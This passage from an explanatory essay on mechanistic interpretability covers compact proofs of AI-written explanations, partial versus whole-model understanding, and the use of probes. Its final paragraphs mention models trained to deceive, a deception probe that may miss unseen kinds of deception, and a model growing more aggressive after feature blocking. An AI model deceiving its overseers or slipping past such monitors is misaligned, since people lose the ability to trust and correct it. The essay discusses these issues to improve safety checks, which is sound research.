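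*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can assess mechanistic explanations obtained by other methods. In principle, these include explanations written by an AI. If such an explanation made a proof much shorter without weakening the guarantee, it would have captured something real about the network, and nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

But the proof would not show that any person understood the explanation. A computer could use a list of 10,000 interlocking rules just as well as a sentence about copying the largest number. The method therefore helps separate two questions that people often confuse: whether a network has structure that an explanation can use, and whether humans can follow that explanation. So far, nobody has reported an explanation that shortens a proof but people cannot learn.

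### Is partial understanding enough?

Many researchers no longer aim to explain whole models. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained why they had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. They now start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes", which check a model's activations for one particular thing. He favors them because they work, though he considers them boring. He wants to combine several methods, each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe.

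On this view, a hospital can use a network more safely without understanding all of it. The hospital may need to know only whether the diagnosis depends on rulers. A researcher can find that out without describing any individual neurons, and the people who have to act on the answer can understand it.

Cammarata suggests the opposite strategy of trying to understand the whole network, which, in keeping with his comparison to a crossword, he thinks "may be easier than understanding just the parts we care about most". A researcher who looks only for "deception" may find a vague average of many different mechanisms. The experiment in which blocking features for security risks made a model more aggressive somewhat supports this worry. But the claim that a complete explanation would be easier is still speculative.

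The pace of AI development is a reason to accept partial understanding for now. Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that AI models are outpacing people's ability to explain them. If a team takes a year to catalogue a model, the developer may have replaced it by the time they finish. Automated methods could produce the catalogue sooner, but they would not make people read it any faster.

Partial understanding can make people too confident, which Barez and colleagues list among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A probe for deception could miss a kind of deception absent from its training examples, and a company that saw no warning might release the model with fewer other checks. Using the probe would be safer if the company knew how often it missed deception in models that researchers had trained to deceive.
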